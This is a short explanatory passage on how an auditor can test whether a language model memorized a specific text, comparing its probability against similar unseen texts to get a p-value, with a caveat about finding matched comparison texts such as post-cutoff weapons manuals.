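If the auditor also wants to show that the model memorized the passage, a match isn't enough. Cooper and colleagues propose comparing the probability that the model gives the passage with the probabilities it gives to similar texts it can't have seen:

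p = (1 + number of unseen texts that score at least as high) ÷ (number of unseen texts + 1)

If the passage scores higher than all 99 texts the model wasn't trained on, p is 1/100. An auditor who claims memorization only when p is 0.01 or lower will be wrong in at most 1% of tests on passages that weren't in the training data. This holds only if the comparison texts resemble the passage in source, length and style. To test a weapons manual, the auditor would need similar manuals written after the model's training cutoff, and very few may exist.
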